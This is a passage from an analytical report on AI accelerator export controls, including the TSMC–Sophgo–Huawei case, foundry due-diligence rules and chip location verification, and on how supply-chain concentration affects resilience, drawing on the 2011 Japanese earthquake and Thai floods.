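The Commerce Department first placed restrictions on TSMC. In January 2025 it added Sophgo and linked firms to its Entity List, in a batch of 25 companies based in China and two in Singapore, according to South China Morning Post's *US blacklists company that ordered TSMC chip found in Huawei processor* (2025). Suppliers need a licence to sell to companies on the list. In April 2025 Reuters reported that TSMC might have to pay $1 billion or more to settle the investigation. The law allows a fine of up to twice the value of the illegal transactions, so $1 billion would imply orders worth at least $500 million.

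Actual fines can be much smaller than the maximum. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC faces $1 billion US fine for making chips for blacklisted Huawei* notes that Seagate paid $300 million in 2023 for sending Huawei $1.1 billion worth of hard disks, a fine equal to 27 percent of their value. At the same ratio, the fine for $500 million of dies would be about $140 million. When that article appeared, the department had not issued a proposed charging letter, the usual first step, which lists the violations and gives the company 30 days to respond. No penalty against TSMC appears to have been made public since. Even the full $1 billion would be less than 2 percent of what TSMC plans to invest in 2026.

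A year after the first discovery, TechInsights opened several samples of the 910C and again found TSMC dies, this time beside older high-bandwidth memory from Samsung and SK hynix (Bloomberg Government, *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips*, 2025). Counting memory stacks should in theory expose hidden accelerators, but in this case someone would have had to compare the memory makers' customers with TSMC's, and nobody had that job. The memory sales may also have been legal, because the United States did not control exports of such memory until December 2024.

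No check at the factory caught any of this. The laboratory TechInsights found it by buying the finished product and opening it, but by then Huawei already had the chips. Concentration made the laboratory's work easier in one respect, because very few companies could have made such a die and TechInsights only had to tell TSMC's work from SMIC's.

### Who may vouch for a chip

The department's longer-term response was the foundry due-diligence rule, which took effect on 16 January 2025 and required compliance from the end of that month. Before the rule, a foundry could largely rely on what a customer told it about a chip's performance. Now it must assume that an advanced chip is a controlled AI chip until a trusted party shows that it isn't.

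1. The foundry looks at the manufacturing process. The presumption covers any logic chip made at 16/14 nm or below, or with non-planar transistors (ones that stand up from the silicon surface), as the law firm Wilson Sonsini summarises it. Exporting such a chip requires a licence, whatever the destination.
2. A trusted designer can lift the presumption. It must be an "approved" designer, which the bureau has vetted and listed by name, or an "authorized" one, which meets set criteria. It gives the foundry a datasheet or a signed statement of the chip's performance.
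3. Without a trusted designer, the foundry can package the die itself, outside Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China. It then attests that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
4. An outside packaging company can do the same if the bureau has approved it.
5. The foundry reports to the bureau every quarter on the chips it ships for authorized designers. The first report covered 31 January to 30 April 2025, according to PolicyRisk's *Government Makes Computer Chip Exports Even More Bureaucratic Nightmare*.

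Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Establishes Export Control Framework* (2025) explains that the designer's statement must give the chip's total processing performance and its performance density. Total processing performance is the number of operations a chip can do each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 can do about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores 989 × 16 ≈ 15,800. The limit when the rule came out was 4,800. Performance density is total processing performance divided by the area of the die, and it catches smaller chips that a buyer could combine.

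A foundry cannot easily check either number, as the bureau said. The bureau preferred tests based on the manufacturing process, which the foundry knows because it runs it, and on the transistor count, which the foundry and the packaging company can establish together. Those tests do not apply to approved designers. For them, the rule still relies on a company's word, though the government has now reviewed that company.

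Sophgo's order would have failed at every step of the rule. The dies were well below 16 nm. Sophgo was a Chinese firm, so it could not have been an authorized designer, and nobody had approved it. A die with 43 billion transistors would have been too big for the packaging routes. TSMC would have needed a licence and would almost certainly not have got one. The rule gives much less protection against a front company that is based in a friendly country and has acquired trusted status. In that case, the outcome depends on how well the bureau checks applicants.

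That checking is behind schedule. Authorized status was meant to last only until designers applied for approval, with a deadline of 13 April 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the deadline to 31 December 2026, partly to give the bureau more time to process applications, and applicants can keep the status for 180 days after that. The bureau expected the extension to bring in about 20 more approved designers. In August 2026, a member of Congress was still asking the government to enforce the due-diligence requirement, according to Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation*. This suggests that at least some people in Washington thought the requirement was mostly unenforced.

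The rule is still in force and has been stricter since 19 November 2026. It is separate from the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme issued in the same month as this rule, which the Trump administration never enforced. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) formally abolished the diffusion rule but kept the foundry presumption and reduced the ways around it. The change affects designers that are neither approved nor authorized, depending on where they or their ultimate parent companies are based, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (Morrison Foerster, 2026). *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* (Morales, 2026) reports that a foundry can no longer infer the performance of these designers' chips from the specifications it receives.

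TSMC reacted within a day or so. *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (The Straits Times, 2026) cites sources who say the company will halt some Chinese AI chip orders at 16 nm and below unless the customer gets an American licence. Chinese designers will mostly be limited to 28 nm and 40 nm processes, without high-bandwidth memory or advanced packaging. Advocates of concentration have this kind of control in mind, where one government's rule change and one company's response affect chip designers across a whole country. The drawback is that 16 nm is a decade-old process, and Morales warns of trouble for phone, television and car chips too.

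### After the sale

All of these checks apply at or before the first sale, and chips are much harder to track from a factory after that. Epoch AI's figures are the best available attempt at a census, but they are easy to misread, especially the 4.5 million chips left over after Epoch traced 15.7 million to an owner.

The remainder is not an estimate of smuggling, because China bought many chips legally, including models Nvidia slowed down to fit the export rules, and makes some of its own. A university or a small cloud company can also own a few hundred accelerators without appearing in any source Epoch would read. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude only that somewhere between hundreds of thousands and millions of chips have no known owner. Some of those chips could be in hidden data centres, but this finding does not show that any such data centres exist.

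Epoch's figure of 15.7 million would not satisfy an inspector, because Epoch did not physically count the chips. A company's total could still be right even if several thousand of its chips had gone somewhere else.

Estimates of smuggling are rough. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, Grunewald and Fist (2025) estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because the evidence consists of court cases, press reports and traders' claims. Barnett points out that smuggled chips may leave no formal records, so the financial and supply-chain data that help trace ordinary chips would miss them. The estimate is also two years old, and the trade may have grown or shrunk a good deal since.

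Even so, the figure gives a sense of scale. Two million dies are enough for about a million of Huawei's two-die processors, before losses in packaging, which is about seven times the middle estimate for a year of smuggling. This comparison slightly overstates the difference, since Nvidia's chips are individually better and Sophgo's orders may have run over more than one year. But it suggests that a single mistake about a customer's identity at a concentrated foundry can matter more than many shipments smuggled in suitcases or relabelled servers.

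Proposals for international agreements cover this stage unevenly. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found that seven include a registry of where chips are, but only two include any measure to detect illegal trade in chips. A registry depends on owners to report honestly, which smugglers won't do.

The American government has so far dealt with the problem mostly through licences. The November 2026 rule added a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which it describes as having a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter files reports. Licences only help if someone follows up when chips are diverted. Lawmakers are examining whether officials mishandled one diversion investigation involving Nvidia. House Democrats have asked for the records of a related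 inquiry in Singapore, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

A more direct approach is to have the chips report their location. The main proposal in Congress is the Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025. It would require export-controlled AI chips to have a way to verify their location within 180 days of the bill becoming law, and exporters would have to tell the Commerce Department if they learned that a chip had been diverted. The department appears not to have added a location requirement in November 2026, since Morrison Foerster's summary of the changes does not list one. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built its own location software, which customers could choose to install.

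The usual technical proposal relies on the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a challenge, the chip signs it with a secret key that only it holds, and the server times the reply. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and they have to go both ways, so

maximum distance in kilometres = 100 × round-trip time in milliseconds

If a chip replies to a server within 5 milliseconds, it is within 500 kilometres of that server. Such a reply to a server in Singapore rules out Hong Kong, which is about 2,600 kilometres away, because a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. A slow reply does not prove that the chip is far away, because the network might just be congested. The inspector therefore needs servers fairly close to every declared site. A chip that has been switched off or cut off from the internet does not reply. If 5,000 chips did not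 reply, that would be a good reason to send someone to look for them, but it would not show where to look.

Governments also care about who uses a chip, and its location is only a proxy for that. A Chinese company can rent accelerators in Malaysia without moving any of them. The November rule tries to address this by requiring a licence for chips bound for data centres that provide companies headquartered in China, or in other embargoed countries, with more than 12 million points of total processing performance (about 760 H100s). Enforcing the rule depends on data centres identifying their customers correctly, which TSMC failed to do.

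### Comparing a chip with its design file

In the Sophgo case, as far as anyone knows, TSMC printed exactly the layout that Sophgo sent. An inspector who compared the dies with the design file would have found no mismatch, because the file already described a Huawei processor. Such a comparison is useful only if someone has first examined and approved the design.

A remaining worry is that somebody alters the chip between the design file and the finished wafer, for instance to disable a logging feature or add a back door. *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Moos, Becker and colleagues, 2023) is the most informative public test of whether inspectors could notice such a change. The test used four chips, made on 90, 65, 40 and 28 nm processes, for which the researchers had both the manufactured silicon and the original design files.

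The red team made small changes to the design files because having a foundry make altered chips would have been slow and expensive. Changing the files creates the same kind of mismatch. The blue team, which did not know what the changes were or where to look, photographed the chips with a scanning electron microscope and compared the pictures with the altered files. Its software checked the chips one standard cell at a time. Standard cells are small, ready-made blocks of transistors that designers use to build digital circuits.

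The blue team found 37 of the 40 changes, including every one on the three older processes. The three it missed were on the 28 nm chip. It also raised about 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million cells, or one for every 3,000. The researchers thought better images would have helped with the 28 nm chip, where a speck of dust can cover several cells. They had not used a clean room or a microscope designed for photographing chips.

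This result is encouraging for a university laboratory and shows that the basic method works. But 28 nm was already an old process at the time, and the only misses came at the newest end of the range tested. TSMC's 3 nm process fits more than ten times as many transistors into the same area. Some of the newest processes also run power wiring along the back of the wafer, so metal is in the way on both sides of the transistors.

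Large chips are harder to check. The large dies in current AI accelerators have around 100 billion transistors. If half of those are in standard cells of ten transistors each, there are 5 billion cells to compare. At the study's rate of false alarms, the software would flag about 1.7 million of them by mistake. A person who spent ten seconds on each would need about 4,600 hours, or more than two working years, for one die. Better software would reduce this work, and AI systems ought to be good at this sort of task, but the error rate would have to fall a long way.

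Taking the pictures is also slow. If the microscope needs pixels 5 nanometres across to show the details of an 800 square millimetre die, one layer requires 32 trillion pixels. At 10 million pixels a second, a single microscope would take 37 days to image that layer, and a chip has many layers. Removing the upper layers to reach the transistors also destroys the die, so nobody can test a chip this way and then install it.

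How much that matters depends on the kind of tampering. If someone altered the masks, all the dies would have the same fault, and an inspector could find it by examining one. If only 1 percent of the dies were altered, the inspector would have to examine about 300 chosen at random for a 95 percent chance of including a bad one (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). At 37 days each, that is 30 years of microscope time for a single layer. It would be more sensible for an inspectorate to guard the masks and watch which ones go into the machines than to buy 100 microscopes to speed up the work.

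Having few fabs makes guarding easier because there are fewer mask rooms to watch. It doesn't speed up microscope inspection, which takes as long for a die from Tainan as for one from anywhere else. Concentration clearly makes it easier to establish how many chips were made, since an inspector with access to a few plants could get the count that outsiders never got for Sophgo's dies. It also gives governments a good place to control the first sale, as TSMC's response in November showed. It does little to show who has the chips after that sale, because by then they are in thousands of buildings and the factory is no longer involved.

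## What makes a supply chain resilient or brittle

A supply chain with few factories is easier to inspect, but its customers have fewer alternative suppliers when one factory stops production. How badly customers suffer depends on how long the stoppage lasts, how much stock they hold and whether anyone else can make the same part.

A resilient supply can stop for a while without users running short, whereas robustness is the ability to withstand a shock without stopping. A fab that keeps working through a strong earthquake is robust against earthquakes. If it is the only fab of its kind and its customers hold no stocks, the supply is still not resilient, because a fire or a strike could stop the plant and leave customers without chips. A rather fragile plant can be part of a resilient supply if there are ample stocks and a second source.

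Efficiency often reduces resilience. Spare stock and idle production lines cost money every year and earn nothing until something goes wrong, so a company that judges its managers on cost tends to cut both. David Simchi-Levi, a supply chain researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), told MIT News that companies in many industries had spent years focusing mostly on cutting costs.

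Self-sufficiency, or making things at home, protects a country against a foreign government that withholds supply, but not against accidents. A country that gets all its chips from one domestic fab is self-sufficient, but it could lose its entire supply in one fire. A country that imports from plants on three continents could probably keep getting chips if one of them burned down.

A supply chain is brittle if a small, local failure causes a large and lasting loss elsewhere. For example, a fault at one chemical plant that held up accelerator production for six months would show that the chip supply was brittle. A war that destroyed every fab in Taiwan would not show brittleness by this definition, because the initial damage would be enormous.

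### Time to recover and time to survive

The most useful way to measure resilience comes from the car industry. *Identifying Risks and Mitigating Disruptions in the Automotive Supply Chain* (Simchi-Levi, Schmidt and colleagues, 2015) describes three years of work with Ford, which bought parts directly from 1,400 companies at about 4,400 sites. Ford's managers thought a conventional risk analysis of all the sites would take two or three years and be obsolete by the end. It would also have required the probability of a flood or fire at each site, which nobody can estimate well. The researchers left out the probabilities and asked what would happen to Ford if a given site stopped operating for any reason.

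One way to assess a supply chain's resilience is to compare two lengths of time. Time to recover is how long a stopped site needs to return to full operation. Time to survive is how long the rest of the system can continue without loss after the site stops. If a Ford supplier needs three weeks to recover and Ford can survive for five, Ford loses nothing. If Ford can survive for only one week, it faces two weeks of losses.

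The researchers' software simulated closing each site in turn for as long as it would take to recover. It then looked for the least damaging response, which could involve moving stocks, switching suppliers or idling some assembly plants. Of 4,534 sites, 2,773 could stop without reducing Ford's vehicle output, while 408 would cause very large losses. The amount Ford spent at a site did not predict the damage from losing it. One of the high-risk parts was a sensor that the purchasing department had given little attention because it was cheap.

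Recovery times came from suppliers, who tend to be optimistic about them. Ford could work out survival times from its own data on stocks and alternative sources, so it made sense to start with those and question the suppliers with short survival times. Many of the survival times were under a week.

The results probably understate the losses, because the software always finds the best response and managers in a crisis may not. A stopped supplier may also serve several customers, who would then all turn to the same backup suppliers. Simchi-Levi and colleagues say their model can be extended to cover this. It would matter a great deal for accelerators, because if TSMC stopped production, its customers would all turn to Samsung and Intel at once.

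They also argue that the damage usually depends on how long a stoppage lasts, whatever caused it. That seems right for a fire at one plant, but it is less true of a blockade, which could also stop the backup plant and keep finished stocks from reaching customers.

### Calculating the shortfall

The size of a shortage follows from a few quantities. With everything measured in weeks of total demand,

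shortfall = share of supply lost × weeks stopped − stocks − extra output from other plants

and a negative result means no shortage. Suppose a plant with 40 percent of supply stops for 12 weeks, stocks equal 4 weeks of total demand, and no other plant can increase its output. The lost output is 0.4 × 12 = 4.8 weeks of demand. Stocks cover 4 of those, so the shortfall is 0.8 weeks.

If the plant has 90 percent of supply, the lost output is 10.8 weeks and the shortfall is 6.8 weeks. The plant's share is slightly more than double that in the first case, but the shortfall is eight and a half times as large because the same 4 weeks of stock have to cover a much bigger loss. Users also run out sooner, with the time to survive falling from 10 weeks (4/0.4) to about 4.4 weeks (4/0.9).

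The table changes one thing at a time from this starting point.

| Change | Shortfall if the plant has 40% of supply (weeks of demand) | Shortfall if it has 90% (weeks of demand) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 6.8 |
| Stocks doubled to 8 weeks | 0 | 2.8 |
| Stoppage halved to 6 weeks | 0 | 1.4 |
| Other plants raise their output by 20% at once | 0 | 6.6 |
| Stoppage lasts two years | 37.6 | 89.6 |

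Any one of the three improvements is enough to prevent a shortage when the plant has 40 percent of supply, but none is enough when it has 90 percent. At 90 percent, spare capacity at other plants makes almost no difference, because those plants produce only 10 percent of supply and increasing their output by a fifth covers only 2 percent of demand. When they produce 60 percent, the same increase covers 12 percent. Concentration therefore increases the loss and leaves less production elsewhere to make up for it.

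One more week of stock reduces the shortfall by a full week, while repairing the 90 percent plant a week sooner reduces it by 0.9 weeks. But repair times vary far more than stocks do. Replacing a destroyed fab could take two years or more, and nobody is likely to stockpile two years' worth of accelerators while newer models come out. In the two-year case, doubling the stocks reduces the shortfall only from 89.6 weeks to 85.6. Stocks therefore work well for short stoppages, but long ones require other capacity. With the original stocks, other plants would have to add output equal to about 86 percent of world demand from the first day to eliminate the two-year shortfall.

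The calculation is too optimistic in one respect, because it treats stocks as a common pool. They belong to particular companies, some of which will hoard them. Also, a memory stack that a customer has approved for one accelerator may not work in another.

A chip shortage may disrupt AI less than car manufacturing. A car plant needs new chips for every car, but an accelerator already in a data centre keeps working when the supply of new ones stops. A 12-week interruption would delay new data centres and leave existing ones running. People who rely on AI services would be fairly well protected at first, but a company that planned to double its computing power that year would not be.

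### Why cheap parts cause expensive stoppages

The Ford sensor is an example of a more general problem. An accelerator with two processor dies and eight memory stacks cannot make up for a missing stack with an extra die, so

accelerators = the smaller of (dies ÷ 2) and (memory stacks ÷ 8)

If each accelerator needs two dies and eight memory stacks, a packaging plant with 1,000 dies and 4,000 stacks can build 500 accelerators. If a tenth of the stacks fail to arrive, it can build only 450, and 100 good dies are left over. This would be true even if memory were almost free. Economists call a fixed recipe like this a Leontief production function, after Wassily Leontief.

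The cost of a missing part depends mainly on whether there is a substitute. Suppose a product that sells for $100 needs one part that costs $2.50. If 1,000 parts go missing and nothing can replace them, the supplier loses $2,500 of sales and its customer loses $100,000, forty times as much. If the customer can buy a substitute at double the price, it pays an extra $2,500 and keeps selling its product.

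Barrot and Sauvagnat (2016), in *Input Specificity and the Propagation of Idiosyncratic Shocks in Production Networks*, tested how American companies fare between these extremes. They studied 41 natural disasters in the United States between 1978 and 2013 that each did more than $1 billion of damage. Listed American companies must name any customer that accounts for more than a tenth of their sales, so they could identify customers with a supplier headquartered in a disaster county. They excluded supplier-customer pairs less than 300 miles apart to avoid counting customers that the disaster had damaged directly.

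After a disaster at a supplier, its customers' sales growth fell by 2 to 3 percentage points, from an average of about 10 percent a year. The fall was 4 to 5 points if the supplier's industry mostly made differentiated goods, meaning products without a standard market price. Otherwise it was close to zero, apparently because customers bought the standard goods from another supplier.

These suppliers accounted for only about 2.5 percent of their customers' costs, and the suppliers' sales growth fell by around 4 percentage points. If the damage had been proportional to cost, customers would have lost about 4 percent of 2.5 percent, or 0.1 percent of their sales. With a fixed recipe, they would have lost about 4 percent. They actually lost 2 to 3 percent, which is much closer to the fixed-recipe estimate.

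As with the leftover dies in the accelerator example, a disaster at one supplier also hurt the same customer's other suppliers. Their sales growth fell by 3.8 percentage points, even though the disaster had not struck them. Customers' sales did not rise above their normal level afterwards, so the lost sales seem to have been lost for good. Overall, customers lost $2.40 in sales for every dollar of sales their suppliers lost. That figure somewhat overstates the harm to the economy, because the price of a finished product includes the price of its parts. Barrot and Sauvagnat also warn against applying their results to much larger shocks, which companies may prepare for more carefully.

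### What the 2011 earthquake did to other companies

The earthquake and tsunami that struck north-eastern Japan in March 2011 gave economists a much larger test. Carvalho, Nirei and colleagues (2020) used a credit-rating agency's records of the suppliers and customers of about 750,000 Japanese firms, about 21,000 of them in the disaster area. They compared firms one or two supply-chain links away from those in the disaster area with firms further away in the chain.

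In the year after the disaster, sales growth was 3.8 percentage points lower for firms with a supplier in the disaster area and 3.1 points lower for firms with a customer there. It was also 2.8 points lower for firms whose suppliers had a supplier there. For firms inside the area, growth was 3.3 points lower than for firms in the rest of Japan. Firms with a supplier in the area were clearly hit about as hard as firms inside it, but the comparison groups differ, so the figures don't prove that they were hit harder.

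The four prefectures worst affected by the 2011 earthquake and tsunami produced 4.6 percent of Japan's output. Carvalho and colleagues estimate that the disaster reduced national growth by 0.47 percentage points, and that the reduction would have been only 0.21 points if firms inside the area had not traded with firms outside it. Power shortages may also explain some of the damage, since large electricity users around Tokyo had to cut their consumption by 15 percent that summer, but the researchers regard supply links as an additional cause. All these links were between firms in Japan, so buying from domestic suppliers did not shield firms from the disruption.

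The location of an earthquake matters as well as its strength. The same model gives an estimated chance of more than one in ten over 30 years that an earthquake in the Tokai region, one of the main hubs of Japanese manufacturing, reduces national growth by up to 2.17 points.

The shock also reached the United States. Boehm, Flaaen and Pandalai-Nayar (2019), in *Input Linkages and the Transmission of Shocks*, found that output at American subsidiaries of Japanese companies fell by roughly the same percentage as their imports of parts. An earlier working paper, Boehm, Flaaen and Pandalai-Nayar (2015), gives the details. These subsidiaries bought about 22 percent of their inputs from Japan, compared with 1 percent for other firms. The researchers used customs records to follow them month by month and compared them with other multinationals of similar size in similar industries. They had no monthly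 output figures, so they used exports to Canada and Mexico as a proxy, which is reasonable over a few months but does not measure output directly.

They also estimated the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily a firm can use more of one input when another becomes scarce. At zero, a firm must use its inputs in fixed proportions. For the Japanese subsidiaries, the elasticity was 0.2 between Japanese parts and other materials. It was only 0.03 between materials as a whole and the firm's own labour and equipment, so adding workers barely helped a plant that was short of parts. American and other firms that used Japanese parts had somewhat more flexibility, with elasticities of 0.42 to 0.62, but it was still limited.

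Carvalho and colleagues found that Japanese firms could substitute one supplier's goods for another's somewhat more easily than the American study found for subsidiaries. The most likely reason is that the Japanese firms had longer to adjust, since the data cover a full year, whereas the American study covers the six months after the earthquake. The subsidiaries also did most of their trade within their own corporate groups, where parts are likely to be made to order. Leading-edge chips seem closer to the subsidiaries' case, because a processor designed for TSMC's process needs months of redesign before Samsung can make it.

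### The argument that concentration makes supply brittle

The case against concentrated production has three premises:

1. One event can stop the source.
2. Nothing replaces its output in time.
3. Stocks run out before the source recovers.

If all three are true, users run short. If the event was small and the loss is large and lasting, the supply was brittle.

The disaster studies all begin with events that had already stopped a source, so they do not test whether one event can stop a source. That also depends on what counts as the source. An earthquake could stop all of TSMC's Fab 18 in Tainan, but a fire might stop only one of its eight phases, and only an island-wide event could stop everything TSMC makes in Taiwan. A 90 percent market share therefore does not show that a small event could stop that supply.

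There is better evidence that replacements arrive slowly, at least for parts made to a particular design. Trade in general also adjusts slowly. Boehm, Levchenko and Pandalai-Nayar (2023) found in *The Long and Short (Run) of Trade Elasticities* that a tariff adding 1 percent to the cost of imports reduced them by 0.76 percent at first and by about 2 percent after seven to ten years. Buyers would move faster if their supplier stopped producing than if its prices rose by 1 percent. But urgency helps only if another supplier has the capacity, and for the most advanced chips there may be no such supplier.

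Whether stocks run out before a plant is running again depends as much on repair time as on the size of the stocks. Barrot and Sauvagnat found that when a supplier held large inventories, its customers still suffered losses, but about a quarter later. Many of Ford's suppliers could not have stopped for even a week without affecting production. But a plant that is running again in ten days may cause no shortage, however large its market share.

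When a concentrated supplier has stopped in the past and its customers have coped, it is therefore worth finding out which premise failed. If customers used their inventories for a month while engineers repaired the plant, that is evidence that they can withstand a one-month stoppage, but very weak evidence that they could withstand the loss of a fab that takes two years to rebuild.

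## Floods, earthquakes and fires at concentrated suppliers

In October 2011, floods in Thailand stopped a large part of the world's hard-drive production. The hard-drive industry resembled today's accelerator industry in that a few firms made nearly all the drives, many of their plants stood close together, and they shared even fewer parts suppliers. The floods are a good test of the three premises of the brittleness argument: one event can stop the source, nothing replaces its output in time, and stocks run out before supply recovers.

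### Why the drive makers stood on a flood plain

The Chao Phraya river drains central Thailand and runs past Bangkok to the sea. Between May and October 2011, its basin got 43 percent more rain than usual, an amount expected about once in 50 years, according to METI's *Floods in Thailand that caused a significant impact on trade environment* (2012), a chapter in the Japanese economy ministry's yearly trade report. Two large dams upstream were full by early October. The lower river is very flat and its channel can carry less water further south, so the flood broke through gates and levees and spread slowly over low ground, much of it old marsh, where the electronics industry had built its factories.

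Companies had sensible reasons for building there. Thailand's Board of Investment gave longer tax holidays to factories further from Bangkok. A plant on an industrial estate in Ayutthaya province, just outside the innermost zone, paid no corporate income tax for five years instead of three, and it was within an hour or two of the capital. Electronic parts are light and valuable, so companies could fly them out from nearby Don Mueang airport. Chip plants also needed a lot of water. Once some firms had moved in, their suppliers and customers followed. Carmakers ship heavy goods by sea, so most of them had built on the coast south-east of Bangkok, which stayed dry.

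Tax cannot be the whole explanation, because two of the flooded estates were in Pathum Thani province, inside the innermost zone. The marsh did not make a disaster inevitable either. Some experts told METI's researchers that the levees around the estates could withstand only a one-in-ten-year flood.

Floods hit seven estates with 804 companies between 4 and 20 October. The table takes its dates from METI and its drainage and reopening figures from *Flood Risks and Impacts* (Haraguchi and Lall, 2013), a background paper for a United Nations report on disasters.

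| Estate | Companies | Flooded (October 2011) | Days until drained | Factories at least partly reopened by June 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory Land | 93 | 15 | 33 | 100% |
| Bang Pa-in | 84 | 14 | 35 | 86% |
| Hi-Tech | 143 | 13 | 44 | 71% |
| Bangkadi | 34 | 20 | 46 | 67% |
| Rojana | 218 | 9 | 51 | 72% |
| Nava Nakorn | 190 | 17 | 53 | 71% |
| Saha Rattana Nakorn | 42 | 4 | 62 | 59% |

The longer an estate was under water, the fewer of its factories had reopened by the following summer, with small exceptions. In June 2012, only 40 percent of all the factories were back at their old output, and 7 percent had closed for good. The last estate flooded 16 days after the first, so many firms might have had time to move machinery, but Japanese companies complained that the official warnings were late, confusing and in Thai.

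### Drives, prices and profits

Thailand made 43 percent of the world's hard drives in 2010. Estimates of how much of the world's capacity the 2011 flood stopped differ by a factor of two. The research firm IDC, quoted in Channel Insider's *Thai Floods Impact Hard Disk Drive, PC Shipments* (2011), estimated in early November that the flood had directly hit nearly half of Thailand's capacity, or about a fifth of the world's. Western Digital's annual report, *Form 10-K* (2012), put the loss at about 45 percent of the industry's assembly capacity. IDC counted only plants that the flood had reached, and Western Digital presumably included dry plants that could not work. Haraguchi and Lall report that the industry's five main manufacturers shipped 175.2 million drives in the third quarter of 2011 and 123.3 million in the fourth, a drop of 30 percent, which is between the two estimates.

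Western Digital, then the largest hard-drive maker, had plants on the Bang Pa-in and Nava Nakorn estates, which were under up to two metres of water. Its shipments fell by 51 percent, from 57.8 million drives to 28.5 million. The flood also submerged the plant that made its sliders, the tiny blocks that carry a magnetic head over the spinning disk. That plant had supplied most of the company's heads, so its factories in Malaysia, which had not flooded, could not simply take over. The company later extended slider production to Malaysia, but it did not ship drives containing those sliders until the second quarter of 2012.

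Seagate, its main rival, had two factories in Thailand, and both stayed dry. Seagate ran short of parts, but its shipments fell by only 8 percent, from 50.8 million drives to about 47 million, and it became the largest drive maker. Both companies depended on the Japanese company Nidec, which made nearly all of the motors that spin the disks. Firstpost, an Indian news site, reported that about 90 percent of Nidec's capacity was flooded or inaccessible. That figure is very unlikely to describe Nidec's capacity worldwide, because drive shipments would then have fallen by much more than 30 percent, unless the drive makers had very large stocks of motors.

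Western Digital produced its first drive 46 days after the flood, and the plant needed another couple of months to reach normal capacity, according to IEEE Spectrum's *The Lessons of Thailand’s Flood*. The company's annual report dates the restart to the first quarter of 2012, so the early output was probably small. Toshiba took 114 days to restart its Thai plant and made some drives in the Philippines in the meantime.

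Stocks covered much less time than these stoppages lasted. An executive at Probrand, a computer supplier, estimated that the industry had 28 days of finished drives when the floods began and that the factories would be shut for at least 56 days, according to eWeek's *Thailand Flooding Could Impact Global HDD Production Until Spring 2012* (2011). UNCTAD's *Floods, 2011*, a United Nations case study, reports that computer makers usually hold four to six weeks of stock.

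However, comparing 28 days with 56 would be valid only if every drive factory in the world had stopped. A 30 percent fall over a 13-week quarter is a loss of 0.3 × 13 = 3.9 weeks of normal supply, which four weeks of stock could in principle have covered. But a company that expects another bad quarter will not use up all its stock, and firms with plenty of drives had no reason to give them to competitors. By early 2012 some computer makers were limiting their own shipments for lack of drives.

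Some drive makers may also have held stock back. METI's figures show that drive stocks in Thailand halved between September and November 2011. By February 2012 they were slightly higher than a year earlier, but buyers still found drives scarce. METI suggested that manufacturers were rebuilding stocks before delivering, or that those who had escaped the flood were restricting shipments to keep prices high. It gave no direct evidence for the second explanation.

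Desktop drive prices rose 80 to 190 percent and laptop drive prices rose 80 to 150 percent, according to Haraguchi and Lall. Western Digital's average price for the full financial year rose less, from $45 to $62, or 38 percent. That average includes a quarter before the flood, and large computer makers probably had contracts that gave them more protection than individual buyers had.

Hard drive prices took almost two years to return to their old level, according to the Bangkok Post's *Mitigating supply chain disruption risks from natural disasters*. Production recovered much sooner. Western Digital regained first place in the second quarter of 2012, shipping 71 million drives compared with Seagate's 66 million, according to Channel Daily News (2012). Western Digital's total now included the drive business it had bought from Hitachi in March. Seagate blamed a disappointing quarter partly on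 the industry's fast recovery, according to StorageNewsletter's *Seagate* (2012).

Prices therefore stayed high for perhaps a year after most of the drive supply had returned. Mergers are a likely reason. Seagate had taken over Samsung's drive business at about the time Western Digital was buying Hitachi's, and in *Hard disk drive prices will remain high until 2014* (2012), Supply Chain HQ expected the mergers to keep prices up. The industry was already becoming more concentrated when the flood hit, so it is hard to say how much of the later price rise came from the flood and how much from the mergers.

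Western Digital's profit more than doubled in the financial year of the flood, from $726 million to $1.6 billion, even though its profit in the flood quarter fell to $145 million from $225 million a year earlier. Seagate's profit rose in that quarter from $150 million to $563 million. The flood cost Western Digital $214 million in damaged equipment, repairs, ruined stock and idle workers' wages, after some insurance payments. But over the year it sold 202 million drives at an average of $17 more than the year before, which brought in an extra $3.4 billion, sixteen times the cost of the flood. Part of that extra revenue came from Hitachi's business, which sold more of the expensive drives for data centres, but Western Digital attributed the price rise to the shortage.

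Most of the loss therefore fell on the people who bought drives. This suggests that concentrated suppliers can't be relied on to protect their customers out of self-interest. A manufacturer that can raise its prices after a disaster has less reason to spend money on spare plants, though it risks losing customers to a rival whose factories did not flood.

### The chip plants that stopped the car plants

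The floods also closed Thai plants where chip companies assembled and tested their products, as AFP's *Thai floods expected to hit PC shipments into 2012* (2011) noted. According to METI's monthly figures, Thai output of transistors and of one large class of integrated circuits fell to zero in November 2011, which suggests that every Thai plant making them stood on a flooded estate. By December, stocks of those circuits were down to 12 percent of their level at the start of the year. In March 2012, output was still less than half its level a year earlier.

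One company with factories on the Nava Nakorn and Rojana estates made power-supply chips and transistors for cars. METI does not name it, but Haraguchi and Lall think it was very likely ROHM of Japan. The only car assembly plant in Thailand that flooded was a Honda factory, but the country's car output in November was 85 percent lower than a year earlier. METI attributes much of the fall to missing electronic parts.

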